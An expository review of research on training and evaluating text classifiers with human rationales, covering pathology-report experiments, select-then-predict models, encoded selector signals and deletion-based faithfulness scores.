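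| 96,679 further reports | 0.903 | 0.611 | 0.908 | 0.625 |

New reports did better than highlights on every score. The difference was large for the base model, whose macro F1 rose by 0.044 with new reports but only 0.004 with all the highlights. The difference was small for the second model, where highlights produced about 70% of the macro F1 improvement from new reports with a small fraction of the text, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

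Metzner and colleagues conclude that people should label more documents to improve accuracy, rather than highlight text in documents that already have labels. In an earlier dissertation, *Improving Performance of Clinical Text Classification Models with Attention Mechanisms and Rationales*, Metzner (2024) summarises the same line of work more favourably, reporting that added highlights can improve performance and interpretability.

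The advice is sensible for a registry with well over a million labelled reports. Whether it suits other projects depends on what each kind of annotation costs, which the study did not measure. Someone who has already read a report to label it may need only a few more seconds to highlight the reason. Metzner and colleagues agree with Zaidan and colleagues that collecting the label and the rationale together gives the best return.

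The new reports may also have helped by making the training set more like the test set. The original training reports all came from the review process, whereas the test reports were mostly a random sample from the registries. If Metzner and colleagues drew the new reports from the same general pool as the test reports, they would have added, for example, more reports from Utah and Louisiana. Part of the gain would then come from this closer match rather than from whole reports being more useful than highlights. The paper does not break the new reports down by registry, so the size of this effect is unknown.

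Before settling on highlights as extra texts, Metzner and colleagues tried two other ways of building them into the base model. In one, the model also had to predict which words the specialist had highlighted, which lowered macro F1 from 0.547 to 0.525 and left accuracy at 0.881. In the other, an added attention layer used the highlights to control which words it could draw on, which raised macro F1 to 0.573 and accuracy to 0.897. They report that both did worse than using highlights as extra texts, but the attention layer beat the base model with highlights as extra texts, which scored 0.562 and 0.885. Only the second model with highlights as extra texts did better, and that model has an additional attention mechanism.

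### Adding only a few highlights

Highlights are expensive, so Metzner and colleagues also tested the effect of using only a small number. They added 100, 500 or 1,000 highlights for each of ten common cancers and kept all 87,252 reports in the training set. They call this a low-resource scenario, although only the highlights were scarce.

Two models, three quantities of highlights and three levels of filtering gave 18 runs. Macro F1 fell in 15 of them, by at most 0.017, and accuracy never changed by more than 0.3 percentage points. The results for individual cancers followed no clear pattern. The base model's F1 for kidney cancer, for instance, was 0.521 with no highlights, 0.554 with 500 and 0.432 with 1,000.

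Metzner and colleagues suggest several causes. The highlights may be poor, highlights for one cancer may interfere with learning another, or a few fragments may act as noise because they look so unlike the reports. The highlights might also contradict signals that the model finds useful in whole reports, including spurious ones. Chance is a simpler explanation, since training the same network twice from different random starting points can easily produce differences of this size. The published intervals cover only the uncertainty from the limited number of test reports.

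The results for thyroid cancer suggest that something else was also involved. After training on 1,500 thyroid reports, the base model had an F1 of 0 for this cancer, identifying none of the 529 thyroid reports in the test set. Its F1 for prostate cancer was 0.816 with only slightly more training reports, so a shortage of examples can hardly explain the zero. Adding 100 highlights raised the thyroid score to 0.226, but with 1,000 it was only 0.089. The thyroid reports that reached the training set through the review process may differ from ordinary ones, but Metzner and colleagues do not investigate this.

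### Filtering highlights by sufficiency

Removing poor highlights might help, so Metzner and colleagues tried keeping only those with a sufficiency score above 0.2, and then only those above 0.817. They took the higher cut-off from preliminary experiments, where it removed about 88% of the highlights that had led to wrong predictions.

The lower cut-off removed only 2.6% of the highlights but raised the base model's macro F1 by 0.015, almost four times the gain from adding all the highlights. The stricter cut-off removed 16% and did slightly worse than the lower one with both models. This pattern would be odd if sufficiency were a good measure of a highlight's quality. Filtering was no more consistent with only a few highlights per cancer. Metzner and colleagues conclude that sufficiency alone is not a good way to select highlights for training.

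One reason may be that sufficiency depends on how well the model has learned the class. The stricter cut-off kept 95% of the highlights for breast cancer but only 70% of those for pancreatic cancer. Specialists are unlikely to highlight text so much more carefully for breast cancer. The filter probably removed highlights for cancers that the model classified with low confidence, where extra training material would be most useful.

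### Which model produced the probabilities?

Metzner and colleagues found sufficiency scores similar to those for human rationales in non-clinical text, but lower comprehensiveness. They interpret the low comprehensiveness as a sign that a highlight covers only a small part of the relevant information in a report. Common cancers had higher sufficiency and lower comprehensiveness than rare ones. They attribute this mainly to the model's greater confidence on common cancers, not to the quality of the highlights. This is reasonable, because a confident model will often give the right cancer a high probability from either the highlighted text or the rest of the report.

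It is less clear what the scores measure. The standard test uses a single trained model throughout, but Metzner and colleagues write that they used the probabilities from the experiments comparing the three kinds of training. This seems to mean that the probabilities came from three separately trained models, but that is not explicit in the paper.

The difference could be large. Suppose the model trained on whole reports relies entirely on the diagnosis line and gives "colon" a probability of 0.99. Without that line, the probability falls to 0.40, so comprehensiveness is 0.59. Suppose also that another model, trained on complements, has learned to use the pattern of stains and gives "colon" a probability of 0.98 without the diagnosis line. Using 0.98 instead of 0.40 would make comprehensiveness 0.01, although the first model depends completely on the highlighted words.

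Sufficiency could be distorted in the opposite direction. A model trained on rationales is used to short fragments, so it may be more confident on them than a model that has only seen whole reports. If the probabilities did come from separate models, the scores measure how much different models can learn from each part of a report. They would then give little evidence of which words any one model used, and they would not be directly comparable with published scores from the standard test.

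### Where the attention went

Metzner and colleagues also examined the second model's attention weights on the 2,446 test reports with highlights. They measured how much the top 10%, 5% and 2% of words by attention weight overlapped with the specialists' highlights. They acknowledge that researchers dispute whether attention explains a prediction.

The model trained on reports plus highlights had the highest overlap between its attention and the text experts considered important, and the rationale-only model had the lowest. This fits the idea that distribution shift was a problem. Training on texts in which almost every word is relevant does little to teach a model to find the relevant passage in a long report.

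The models trained on complements and on whole reports had similar, intermediate overlap. The complement-trained model therefore gave the highlighted passages about as much attention as the model trained on whole reports, even though its training texts left those passages out. It had probably learned the same kind of wording from other passages and other reports. This is more consistent with redundancy than with the model having learned to rely on different evidence.

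For attention to single words, adding new reports to the training set raised the overlap almost as much as adding highlights did, but for attention to phrases, new reports helped less than highlights. Overlap was also higher when the model's prediction was correct, and it was greatest for highlights of 6 to 15 words. Metzner and colleagues recommend highlights for projects where explanations matter most, but they describe the improvement over extra reports as slight. The improvement is in plausibility, because overlap measures agreement with human highlights.

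### Artifacts as a conjecture

To explain why the rationale-only models did badly, Metzner and colleagues suggest that the models draw on a broad range of information and that words which matter to people may matter less to a model. They also suggest that models may depend on seemingly irrelevant information, spurious correlations or artifacts. They cite other researchers for this last suggestion, but none of their own experiments tests for artifacts.

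They start from the view that a model trained on faithful rationales should ideally perform about as well as one trained on full reports. But this treats what a new model can learn from highlights as evidence of what an existing model uses.

The nearly equal scores on complements and whole reports do not suggest artifacts either, because complements contain legitimate evidence as well as details about institutions. Comparing the scores by registry would have been a first check for artifacts. A model that relied on the names of New Jersey hospitals should lose accuracy on reports from Utah and Louisiana, although differences in how pathologists write in each state could have the same effect.

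## When rationale-only training fails and when it works

The rationale-only pathology models were trained on highlighted fragments but tested on whole reports. Results can be very different when the test documents are also cut down to their highlights. Carton and colleagues did this on six datasets with RoBERTa, a transformer pretrained on a large body of general text. They trained one model on full texts, then tested it on full texts and on only the human rationales from those texts. They trained and tested another model on rationales alone.

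The researchers expected the model trained on full texts to be most accurate, because it has all the information and is trained and tested on the same kind of text. On four datasets, however, at least one of the regimes with rationales was more accurate.

| Dataset | Task | Average words per text | Share in rationale | Did a rationale regime beat full text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie | Is a film review positive or negative? | 774 | 11% | Yes |
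| MultiRC | Is an answer to a question about a passage correct? | 322 | 23% | Yes |
| FEVER | Does a Wikipedia passage support or refute a claim? | 321 | 24% | Yes |
| E-SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | 21 | 25% | Yes |
| SST | Is a snippet of a film review positive or negative? | 19 | 35% | No |
| WikiAttack | Does a comment contain a personal attack? | 52 | 19% | No |

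The model trained on rationales beat the model trained on full texts on four of the six datasets when both were tested on rationales alone. On three of those four, it also beat the full-text score.

Carton and colleagues show these accuracies only as a bar chart, but later studies give figures for three of the datasets. *What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021) reports results for BERT, a similar transformer, trained on full texts. With only the human rationales as input, its accuracy rose from 68.1% to 73.9% on MultiRC, slipped from 90.2% to 89.4% on FEVER, and fell from 89.7% to 73.9% on E-SNLI. In *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models* (Holvoet, 2025), BERT trained on FEVER rationales alone reached 94% accuracy, compared with 92% for full texts.

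### Why the task matters

Answering a MultiRC question depends largely on finding the right sentences, which the annotator has already done. In one passage, Susan invites her friends to a party, and their replies are described one by one. The question is how many people Susan called. A model that had to pick its own words from the passage missed the statement that she has five friends and answered wrongly. Given only the human rationale, the same model answered correctly. Film reviews also contain a lot of less useful text, in the form of long plot summaries that reveal little about the reviewer's opinion. RoBERTa also normally accepts only 512 tokens, so the full-text model may not have received the end of a 774-word review.

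These gains depend on human highlights in the test documents, which annotators chose to justify labels they already knew. A cancer registry could get such highlights for new reports only if it already knew their labels, and then it wouldn't need a classifier.

Knowledge of the label can also leak into the highlight. E-SNLI annotators received different instructions depending on the label they had chosen. Highlights cover close to 40% of the words when one sentence follows from the other, but only 16% when the label is "neutral", meaning that the first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second. A model can therefore learn something about the label from the amount of highlighted text alone. In 2021 experiments by Carton and colleagues, BERT's accuracy on E-SNLI rationales rose from 73.9% to nearly 100% once its training included rationales as well as full texts, which they think is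 probably due to leakage. They conclude that rationales appear less useful than they are when a model has trained only on full texts, because the fragments are unfamiliar, and more useful than they are when it has also trained on rationales.

The "neutral" label has no words of its own to highlight, because the evidence for it is that something is missing. The same is true of a harmless Wikipedia comment. In WikiAttack, the rationale covers 35% of an average attack but less than 5% of an average harmless comment. A rationale-only model could in principle do well just by checking whether any text is left, yet the full-text model still did better, possibly because different people supplied the labels and the highlights. If a comment labelled harmless contains a highlighted insult, the rationale-only model receives the insult without the context that might excuse it. The dataset is also small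 for this purpose, with only 1,049 highlighted comments to divide between training and testing.

SST is unusual because nobody highlighted its texts. Carton and colleagues computed the rationales from people's sentiment ratings of each phrase, keeping a phrase if its rating was stronger than the ratings of all its parts. A nineteen-word snippet has little irrelevant text to remove, and keeping only the rationale may also remove a word such as "though", which can determine which of two opinions prevails.

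### Letting software choose the words

If highlights help at test time, software could supply them. Select-then-predict models pair a selector with a predictor that sees only the selected words, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the film about Iran. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained the two parts together without human highlights. The selector had to choose short, coherent passages that still let the predictor get the label right. On beer reviews, 96% of what it selected for one aspect matched the human highlights.

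Joint training is unstable, though, because each word is either kept or dropped, which makes it hard to calculate how the selector should improve. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, proposed a simpler method called FRESH. An ordinary classifier first trains on full texts. Gradients or attention weights then score each word's importance to that classifier, and an extractor keeps the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring continuous passage. Finally, a new classifier trains and predicts using only the extracted text.

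The table shows macro F1, averaged over several training runs. For each method, it gives the best result among the variants Jain and colleagues tried, which slightly inflates both methods' scores.

| Dataset | Share of text kept | Full text | FRESH | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| AGNews (news topics) | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Evidence Inference (abstracts of clinical trials) | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
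| Movies | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| MultiRC | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

FRESH came within 0.05 of the full-text score on every dataset except SST, where keeping 20% of a text leaves three or four words. A later study, *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023), found that a FRESH classifier could slightly beat a full-text classifier on Yelp reviews, with a macro F1 of 97.1 out of 100 against 96.9, depending on which attribution method chose the words.

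Jain and colleagues also asked people to classify 100 documents from each of two datasets by reading only the extracted text. People judged 92% of the film reviews correctly from continuous passages extracted by FRESH, and 84% from random passages of the same length. A film review therefore expresses its opinion in many places, and a classifier can get the answer right without most of the text. On MultiRC, people got 87% right with human rationales, 69% with FRESH passages and 65% with random ones. FRESH nearly matched the full-text model on MultiRC even though its passages helped people little more than random ones did, perhaps because the full-text model was itself weak.

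FRESH thus shows that a classifier can do well on a small part of a text if another model reads the whole text and chooses that part. The pathology models, by contrast, were trained on an expert's highlights and then had to work without a selector to find the diagnosis line.

### Can the selector pass on the answer?

Jain and colleagues call their explanations faithful by construction, because the final classifier cannot use words it never receives. Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, accept that the selected words cause the prediction but deny that this makes them an explanation. They imagine a selector that classifies the whole text itself, then passes on the first word if its answer is positive and the first two if it is negative. The predictor could match the selector's accuracy just by counting the words, and the "rationale" would not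 explain the classification.

Because this trick is easy to spot, Zheng and colleagues add a more plausible version. The hidden classifier again decides first, but the selector then passes on the three most positive or three most negative words in the text, to match the decision. A reader would find this rationale reasonable, although the decision came before the selection and may have rested on other words. Zheng and colleagues conclude that nobody can accept a rationale as an explanation without understanding how the selector chose it. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell why FRESH selected a particular rationale.

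Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved that joint training can reward such codes. Suppose the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many input features as classes, and training penalises every extra feature the selector picks. The best solution then selects at most one feature per example, because the position of that feature can stand for the class. A pathology report of 594 words has far more positions than the 69 cancer sites in Metzner and colleagues' experiment, so the position of a single word could in principle convey the site. The predictor would need to see where the word came from, for instance because placeholders fill the gaps. If the selected words are joined without placeholders, the code has to rely on something else, such as which words are selected or how many.

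They demonstrated the problem on images. One jointly trained system recognised handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single selected pixel. They then tested the same pixels on an independent evaluator, which had been trained on random subsets of pixels and so could not have learned the code. Its accuracy was 11.4%, about the same as guessing among ten digits. On chest X-rays, the system's accuracy was 75.0% and the evaluator's was 54.0%.

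Holvoet looked for the same behaviour in text, using FEVER because checking a claim requires seeing it. BERT got only 56% right when trained and tested on the Wikipedia passages without the claims. Holvoet then trained select-then-predict models with a penalty for selecting any word of the claim. The best of them selected none of it and still classified 78% to 80% of the test examples correctly. An ordinary full-text model got 49% right from the same selected words. The selectors, which had access to the claims, must have been conveying information about the answer through their choice of words from the passage.

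The penalty pushed these models towards a code, so the experiment mainly shows that text models can learn one. But some of Holvoet's models did something similar without it, selecting only 2% to 4% of the claim and reaching 75% to 77% test accuracy. Others selected more than 90%, although Holvoet had set these models to select either 10% or 20%. Runs with the same setting differed only in their random starting point.

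Zheng and colleagues offer less direct evidence from sentiment classifiers. They replaced single words with near-synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative", and looked only at cases where the prediction stayed the same. The selected words still changed in 33.5% of cases for one model and 22.6% for another. Graduate students who knew machine learning could not reliably predict the changes. They matched 45 of 80 pairs correctly, and guessing would give about 40. This instability makes a selector hard to understand, but it does not show that the selector was sending a code.

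### Keeping the selector honest

One response is to train the selector and the final classifier separately, as FRESH does. The selector then gets no reward for helping the classifier, so the two cannot develop a code together. But the selected words may still reflect what the original full-text classifier predicted, and the final classifier can learn to exploit any such pattern. Jethani and colleagues make the same point about testing explanations by retraining, because a model trained on the selected features can also learn the code.

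Their remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor on random subsets of the input instead of the selector's choices. The predictor then has to rely on what the features ordinarily indicate. On the digits, REAL-X was 93.8% accurate, slightly below the single-pixel system, but the independent evaluator got 86.7% right from REAL-X's selections. Two radiologists who ranked four methods on 50 chest X-rays nearly always put REAL-X first.

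Holvoet instead added a penalty for disagreement between the predictor and a full-text model that reads the same selected words. With 20% of the text selected, the most accurate model got 90% right on the test set. On validation data, the gap between it and the full-text model was 1 percentage point, compared with 7 without the penalty. With 10% selected, the gap for the most accurate model was 12 points with the penalty and 3 without it, so the penalty does not reliably narrow the gap.

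Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, argue that a selector can create a spurious correlation even when the dataset contains none. Suppose that every beer review contains both full stops and commas, and that half the reviews are positive. Punctuation then reveals nothing about the label:

p(positive | review contains a full stop) = p(positive) = 0.5

But if the selector happens to pick full stops from positive reviews and commas from negative ones, the predictor sees a perfect signal:

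p(positive | selector picked a full stop) = 1

The predictor learns to associate full stops with positive reviews, which rewards the selector for picking more of them. Liu and colleagues show a real beer review where a jointly trained model selected only a full stop and predicted "positive", though they say they picked the example for effect.

In their most striking result, a predictor trained on random selections of 10% of each beer review reached about 95% accuracy, whereas a full-text predictor got about 58% right on the same selections. But the 95% is accuracy on the training data, and the predictor did not generalise well to new reviews. Memorising the training examples would produce the same pattern, so the result is weak evidence that the selector creates signals a predictor can use on new text.

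Liu and colleagues tested the idea more directly by training an "attacker" to select words from a review that would make the predictor give the wrong label. It succeeded very often against ordinary jointly trained models. They then taught the predictor to give both labels equal probability whenever it saw the attacker's selections, and the success rate fell to around 50%. A high success rate does not prove that the attacker's words were meaningless, because a review can contain both praise and criticism. But the change also brought the model's own selections closer to human highlights in all nine comparisons on beer reviews with the standard model. The largest improvement in overlap F1 was from 48.8 to 57.8. All these runs used the same random starting point, which matters because Holvoet's results varied so much between runs.

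Expert highlights can also reveal the label through which words are marked, as in E-SNLI, even though no annotator intended this. A model that trains and tests on rationales may therefore be highly accurate because of how people highlighted rather than what the highlighted words mean.

### What could cause the deficit

In the pathology experiment, training on rationales instead of whole reports lowered the base model's accuracy by 8.4 percentage points. Four causes could contribute to this drop, and they require different remedies.

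Highlights may lack whole kinds of evidence. If specialists never highlight stain patterns, a rationale-only model cannot learn what the stains mean, however many highlights it gets. Experiments by Carton and colleagues in 2021 suggest that omissions hurt performance. They randomly removed words from MultiRC rationales before giving them to a BERT model trained on full texts. The model did better with the rationales than with the full passages until about 40% of the rationale words were gone. Adding an equal number of irrelevant words did much less harm. On FEVER and E-SNLI, rationales helped only if they kept more than 90% of their words. Because the words were removed only at test time, these results show how much a trained model needs them, but are only indirect evidence of what a new model would fail to learn without them.

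A highlight also gives the model less text to learn from, even when it contains the right kind of evidence. A report may state the primary site in the diagnosis, the comments and the history, in different words each time. The whole report includes all three wordings, but a highlight usually includes only one. More highlights would supply more of these wordings, but not the kinds of evidence that nobody highlights.

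Distribution shift would hurt performance even if the highlights were complete. One comparison in the 2021 study comes close to isolating this effect. Carton and colleagues either deleted the words outside the rationale or replaced each one with a placeholder, so the model received the same evidence both ways. BERT trained on full texts did worse with placeholders on all three datasets. The difference almost disappeared once its training included rationales in the same form, so it must have come from the unfamiliar format rather than lost information.

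The effect of unfamiliar text also depends on the model. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) trained four transformers of similar size on full texts from six datasets, then tested them on only the rationales. Across the tasks, BERT's confidence in the correct label tended to fall, while that of ModernBERT, a newer relative, tended to rise. Both models received the same words, so the quality of the highlights cannot explain the difference. Deleting words and masking them gave similar results, unlike in the 2021 study.

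The last possible cause is missing negative evidence, meaning text from which a model can learn what does not count towards a label. In whole pathology reports, mentions of other organs provide this evidence, but highlights mostly leave them out. The problem is worse for classes such as "no attack", which may have no highlighted text to learn from.

### A two-by-two design

A classifier can be trained on full text (F) or rationales (R) and tested on either, which gives four experiments. Each is labeled with two letters, the first for the training text and the second for the test text.

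| | Test on full texts | Test on rationales |
|---|---|---|
| **Train on full texts** | FF: the ordinary classifier, for reference | FR: how well an ordinary classifier does with only the highlighted words |
| **Train on rationales** | RF: whether highlights alone can teach a model to classify ordinary documents | RR: how well the highlighted words predict the label when training and test texts match |

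FR falls relative to FF if the rationale lacks information or the model handles short fragments poorly, and rises if the deleted text was misleading. These effects can offset one another. On MultiRC, BERT scored 5.8 points higher when given only the rationale, even though it had never been trained on fragments.

RR removes the mismatch between training and test, so it can help to divide up the rationale-only deficit:

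FF − RF = (FF − RR) + (RR − RF)

FF − RR is the drop in score from having only highlighted words, both to learn from and to classify. RR − RF is the drop from moving a rationale-trained model to whole documents, which includes the effects of distribution shift and missing negative evidence. For the base pathology model, FF is 0.885 and RF is 0.801, a drop of 8.4 points, but RR is unknown. If RR were 0.88, moving to whole reports would account for 7.9 of those points. If it were 0.81, the move would account for only 0.9, and the main problem would be how little the highlights contain.

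However, if the highlights leak the label, RR is too high, and the drop in score from moving to whole documents looks larger than it is. All four scores should also come from the same test documents. In the pathology data, only 2,446 of the 22,012 test reports have highlights, so a fair comparison would have to use only those reports.

No study in the table below filled all four cells.

| Study | FF | FR | RF | RR |
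|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carton and colleagues, 2020 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Carton and colleagues, 2021 | Yes | Yes | No | Only after training on both kinds of text |
| Jain and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Only with rationales chosen by software |
| Holvoet | Yes | Only with rationales chosen by software | No | Yes |
| Kamp and colleagues | Yes | Only as changes in probability | No | No |
| Metzner and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No |

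The good results for training on rationales come from RR, and the poor pathology result comes from RF. These results are compatible, because a model could do very well on highlighted fragments and still do poorly on a whole report. We also can't attribute the difference to medicine, because none of the general datasets has an RF result and the pathology data have no RR result.

Even all four cells would not separate every possible cause of the deficit, so a researcher would need extra training sets. Training on random passages as long as the highlights would show how much of the deficit comes from having less text. Adding a few unhighlighted sentences from the same report to each highlight would supply some negative evidence, but also more text and perhaps more positive evidence. The researcher could instead add only sentences that name an organ other than the primary site, and compare the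 effect with that of adding sentences of equal length that name no organ. If only the sentences with organ names improved accuracy on whole reports, missing negative evidence would be the likely cause.

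## Deleting or isolating the rationale in a trained model

Training experiments each produce a new model, so they can't show which words an existing classifier relies on. A deletion test comes closer because it keeps one trained model fixed and changes only the text.

### Running the test

A researcher first trains a classifier on whole documents, without the highlights, and then freezes its weights. The researcher runs the frozen model on the full text, the rationale and the complement to compute the sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores defined in the first section. If the model kept learning, it would adapt to the shortened texts, and the scores would no longer describe the original classifier.

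The researcher still has to decide what to put in place of the removed words. Carton and colleagues put nothing there, so the remaining words form a shorter text. When a task pairs a passage with a question or claim, they join the two into one text, and in FEVER they always count the claim as part of the rationale.

### How human rationales scored

Carton and colleagues ran the test on four kinds of model, using the six datasets from the previous section. Logistic regression adds up a separate weight for each word, and a random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. An LSTM is an older type of neural network that processes a text word by word. The fourth model, RoBERTa, was the most accurate on every dataset.

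The human rationales did not reliably score well on either measure. On five of the six datasets, they were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or the random forest. Their average sufficiency for RoBERTa was 0.77 on E-SNLI and 0.85 on MultiRC. Their comprehensiveness for RoBERTa was between 0.3 and 0.5, much higher than for the two simplest models.

Weak models are less confident, which raises their sufficiency, so lower sufficiency in better models does not by itself show that they depend less on human rationales. Suppose a two-class model gives its predicted class a probability of at most 0.7, and 0.5 when a text is uninformative. Keeping only a useless highlight then lowers the probability by at most 0.2, so sufficiency is at least 0.8.

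Four of the paper's examples show how differently a poor score can arise.

| Text | What the annotator highlighted | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage about the album *No Way Out* | The release date, but not the title | 0.005 | 0.224 |
| Comment with two personal attacks | One of the attacks | 1.0 | 0.001 |
| A man sits on a couch; the claim is that he is lying on it | The words for sitting and lying | 0.002 | 0.999 |
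| Friendly comment | Nothing | 0.971 | 0 |

The missing title and the second attack are faults in the highlights, as an earlier section explained. In the couch example, Carton and colleagues attribute the result to the model's failure to learn that sitting conflicts with lying down. But the comprehensiveness is 0.999, which means that deleting the highlighted words makes the prediction collapse. The model therefore does seem to use those words, but only together with the rest of the two sentences. The friendly comment scores well on sufficiency because the model predicts "no attack" even for an empty text.

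### Rescaling against an empty text

To correct for such defaults, Carton and colleagues measure how far the whole text moves the model from its prediction for an empty one. They call this distance the null difference:

null difference = max(0, p(full) − p(empty))

They then rescale both scores by it. Their formulas simplify to

normalised sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full) − p(rationale only)) / null difference

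normalised comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full) − p(complement)) / null difference

with any result outside the range from 0 to 1 moved to the nearer end. For the friendly comment, the rationale is itself an empty text, so the two drops are equal and normalised sufficiency is 0 instead of 0.971.

Rescaling also removed most of a gap in FEVER, where deleting the rationale had lowered the model's confidence more when the passage refuted the claim than when it supported it. This suggests that the model leaned towards "supports" by default. In film reviews and MultiRC, rationales for the negative class were still more comprehensive than those for the positive class after rescaling, so a default leaning towards one class cannot explain that difference.

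After rescaling, rationales generally no longer looked more sufficient for weaker models. The exception was logistic regression on SST, where predicted probabilities often lay between 0.5 and 0.7. When the null difference is small, a trivial change in probability can be a large share of it. If the full text gives 0.60, the empty text 0.55 and the complement 0.56, normalised comprehensiveness is 0.8, although deleting the rationale changed the probability by only 0.04.

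The scores also depend on when training stops, so two equally accurate versions of one model can score the same human rationale differently. RoBERTa's accuracy settled after one pass through the training data, but its scores for the same rationales kept changing, most visibly the sufficiency scores on FEVER.

Even rescaled scores are hard to compare between models. Edin and colleagues took the version of the measures that deletes words one at a time and searched for the highest and lowest scores any deletion order could produce. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model, so a score of 0.25 is close to the maximum for the first but poor for the second.

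Rescaling to these limits changed which models seemed to have the most faithful explanations, but it mostly preserved the ranking of attribution methods within a model. However, an approximate search for the limits took about ten minutes for a 512-token text, and the number of model runs grows with the square of the length. The average pathology report in Metzner and colleagues' experiment is twice as long, so it would need at least four times as many runs. For a human rationale, it would take less computation to delete random passages of the same length from the same report and compare the drops.

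### Deleting the rationale a little at a time

A single score cannot show whether a rationale contains filler, repeats itself or works only as a whole. Carton and colleagues therefore removed a random 5% of the rationale's words, then 10%, and so on up to 100%, each time returning the removed words to the complement. They plotted the average normalised scores at each step as two curves.

Suppose a rationale consists of two insults, either of which is enough for the label "attack". After one is removed, the other is still enough for the label, so sufficiency falls slowly. But the removed insult is now in the complement, where it can restore the prediction by itself, so comprehensiveness falls fast. In the couch example, the words for sitting and lying matter only as a pair. Removing one ruins the rationale but adds little to the complement, so the sufficiency curve falls fast and the comprehensiveness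 curve falls slowly.

| Property of the rationale | Sufficiency falls | Comprehensiveness falls |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant: several parts are each enough | Slowly | Fast |
| Mutually dependent: the parts work only together | Fast | Slowly |
| Padded with irrelevant words | Slowly | Slowly |
| Brief: nearly every word counts | Fast | Fast |

Film reviews, SST and WikiAttack had the redundant pattern. E-SNLI had the dependent pattern. MultiRC, where a rationale consists of several sentences that a reader needs to combine, also had it, but less clearly. In FEVER both curves fell fast, which indicates a brief rationale according to the paper's key, although the text at one point describes it as irrelevance. With only six datasets, Carton and colleagues could not tell whether the type of task or the annotation instructions caused these differences.

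These curves measure redundancy only within the highlight. The comprehensiveness of the whole rationale is the better guide to whether the rest of the document repeats the evidence. The method also needs highlights long enough to be shortened gradually, and many of the pathology highlights are too short.

### What a low sufficiency score means

Kamp and colleagues interpret low sufficiency as a sign that the words outside the rationale affect the prediction, which need not mean that the words inside it are weak. Researchers usually suspect instead that the highlight has omitted something. Kamp and colleagues use the unbounded drop in probability, where a larger drop means lower sufficiency, and rename it contextual impact.

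They tested this on six datasets. Four covered arguments, film reviews, hate speech and whether one sentence follows from another. They built the other two from collections made for grammar and name recognition. In these, the model decides whether a sentence contains something such as a person's name, and the rationale is the name itself. The four models were BERT, ModernBERT and two small text generators, Pythia and GPT-Neo, each trained three times per task.

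Kamp and colleagues found no sign that texts with highly sufficient rationales are easier to classify, as they should be if sufficiency measured how informative a highlight is. For some models, the relation was reversed. The correlation between contextual impact and correct predictions was weak to moderate for BERT, sometimes strong for GPT-Neo, and close to zero for ModernBERT.

They then compared the 10% of texts with the highest contextual impact to the 10% with the lowest, using models that had also trained on the highlights. For each model, they chose the task where that training had helped most and the one where it had helped least. On these two tasks, accuracy was higher on the high-impact texts by 62 and 15 percentage points for BERT, 75 and 38 for GPT-Neo, and 9 and 4 for Pythia. For ModernBERT, it was 1 point higher on one task and 7 points lower on the other.

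Part of this result is arithmetic. The probabilities are those of the correct label, so

contextual impact = p(correct label | full text) − p(correct label | rationale)

If the impact score exceeds 0.5, the model must have given the correct label a probability above 0.5 on the full text, so it classified the text correctly. If the score is below −0.5, the full-text probability must be under 0.5, and in a two-class task the prediction must be wrong. Kamp and colleagues report these same thresholds for BERT on argument detection. The arithmetic does not guarantee the accuracy leads above, because they come from models trained separately from those that produced the impact scores. But models trained on the same texts probably classify many of the same texts correctly.

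The arithmetic weakens the claim that context helps classification, but not the warning about low sufficiency. BERT and ModernBERT reacted in opposite ways to the same rationales, as the previous section described, so a highlight can look incomplete with one model and more than complete with the other. The breadth of a highlight also matters. In the hate-speech data, which several people had annotated, keeping every word that anyone had marked gave lower contextual impact in all four models than keeping only the words everyone had marked.

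For a pathology report, then, a low sufficiency score shows only that the rest of the report affects this model's prediction, perhaps just because it supplies the ordinary sentences the model is used to. This may also help explain why Metzner and colleagues gained so little from filtering highlights by sufficiency.

### The objection from unfamiliar texts

Any drop in a model's confidence in a deletion test may come from the lost evidence or from distribution shift, meaning that the altered text is unlike the text the model was trained on. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) used photographs to show how large the second effect can be. A network classified 76.68% of intact images correctly. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with an average colour reduced its accuracy to 0.5%. A new network trained on images damaged in the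 same way reached 63.53%.

Most of the information needed for the task had therefore survived, although the original network could no longer use it. Text classifiers may be less sensitive to deletion, and a human highlight is not a random tenth of the input. Still, a drop in confidence after deletion does not by itself show that the deleted part held information found nowhere else in the input.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this argument misses the main difficulty. They point out that, with a single frozen model, removing the words undoubtedly caused the drop. Asking what the model would have done if it had been familiar with such texts means asking about a different model.

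Their own objection concerns people's expectation that an explanation will show how a model has learned to treat words as evidence. Suppose someone trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words, then measures a word's importance by replacing it with BERT's mask token, which stands for a hidden word. The comparison depends on the model's output for the mask token alone, which the model never saw in this training. That output reflects the random starting weights and other technical settings more than anything the model learned about sentiment. A deletion score for a human rationale can also reflect such arbitrary factors.

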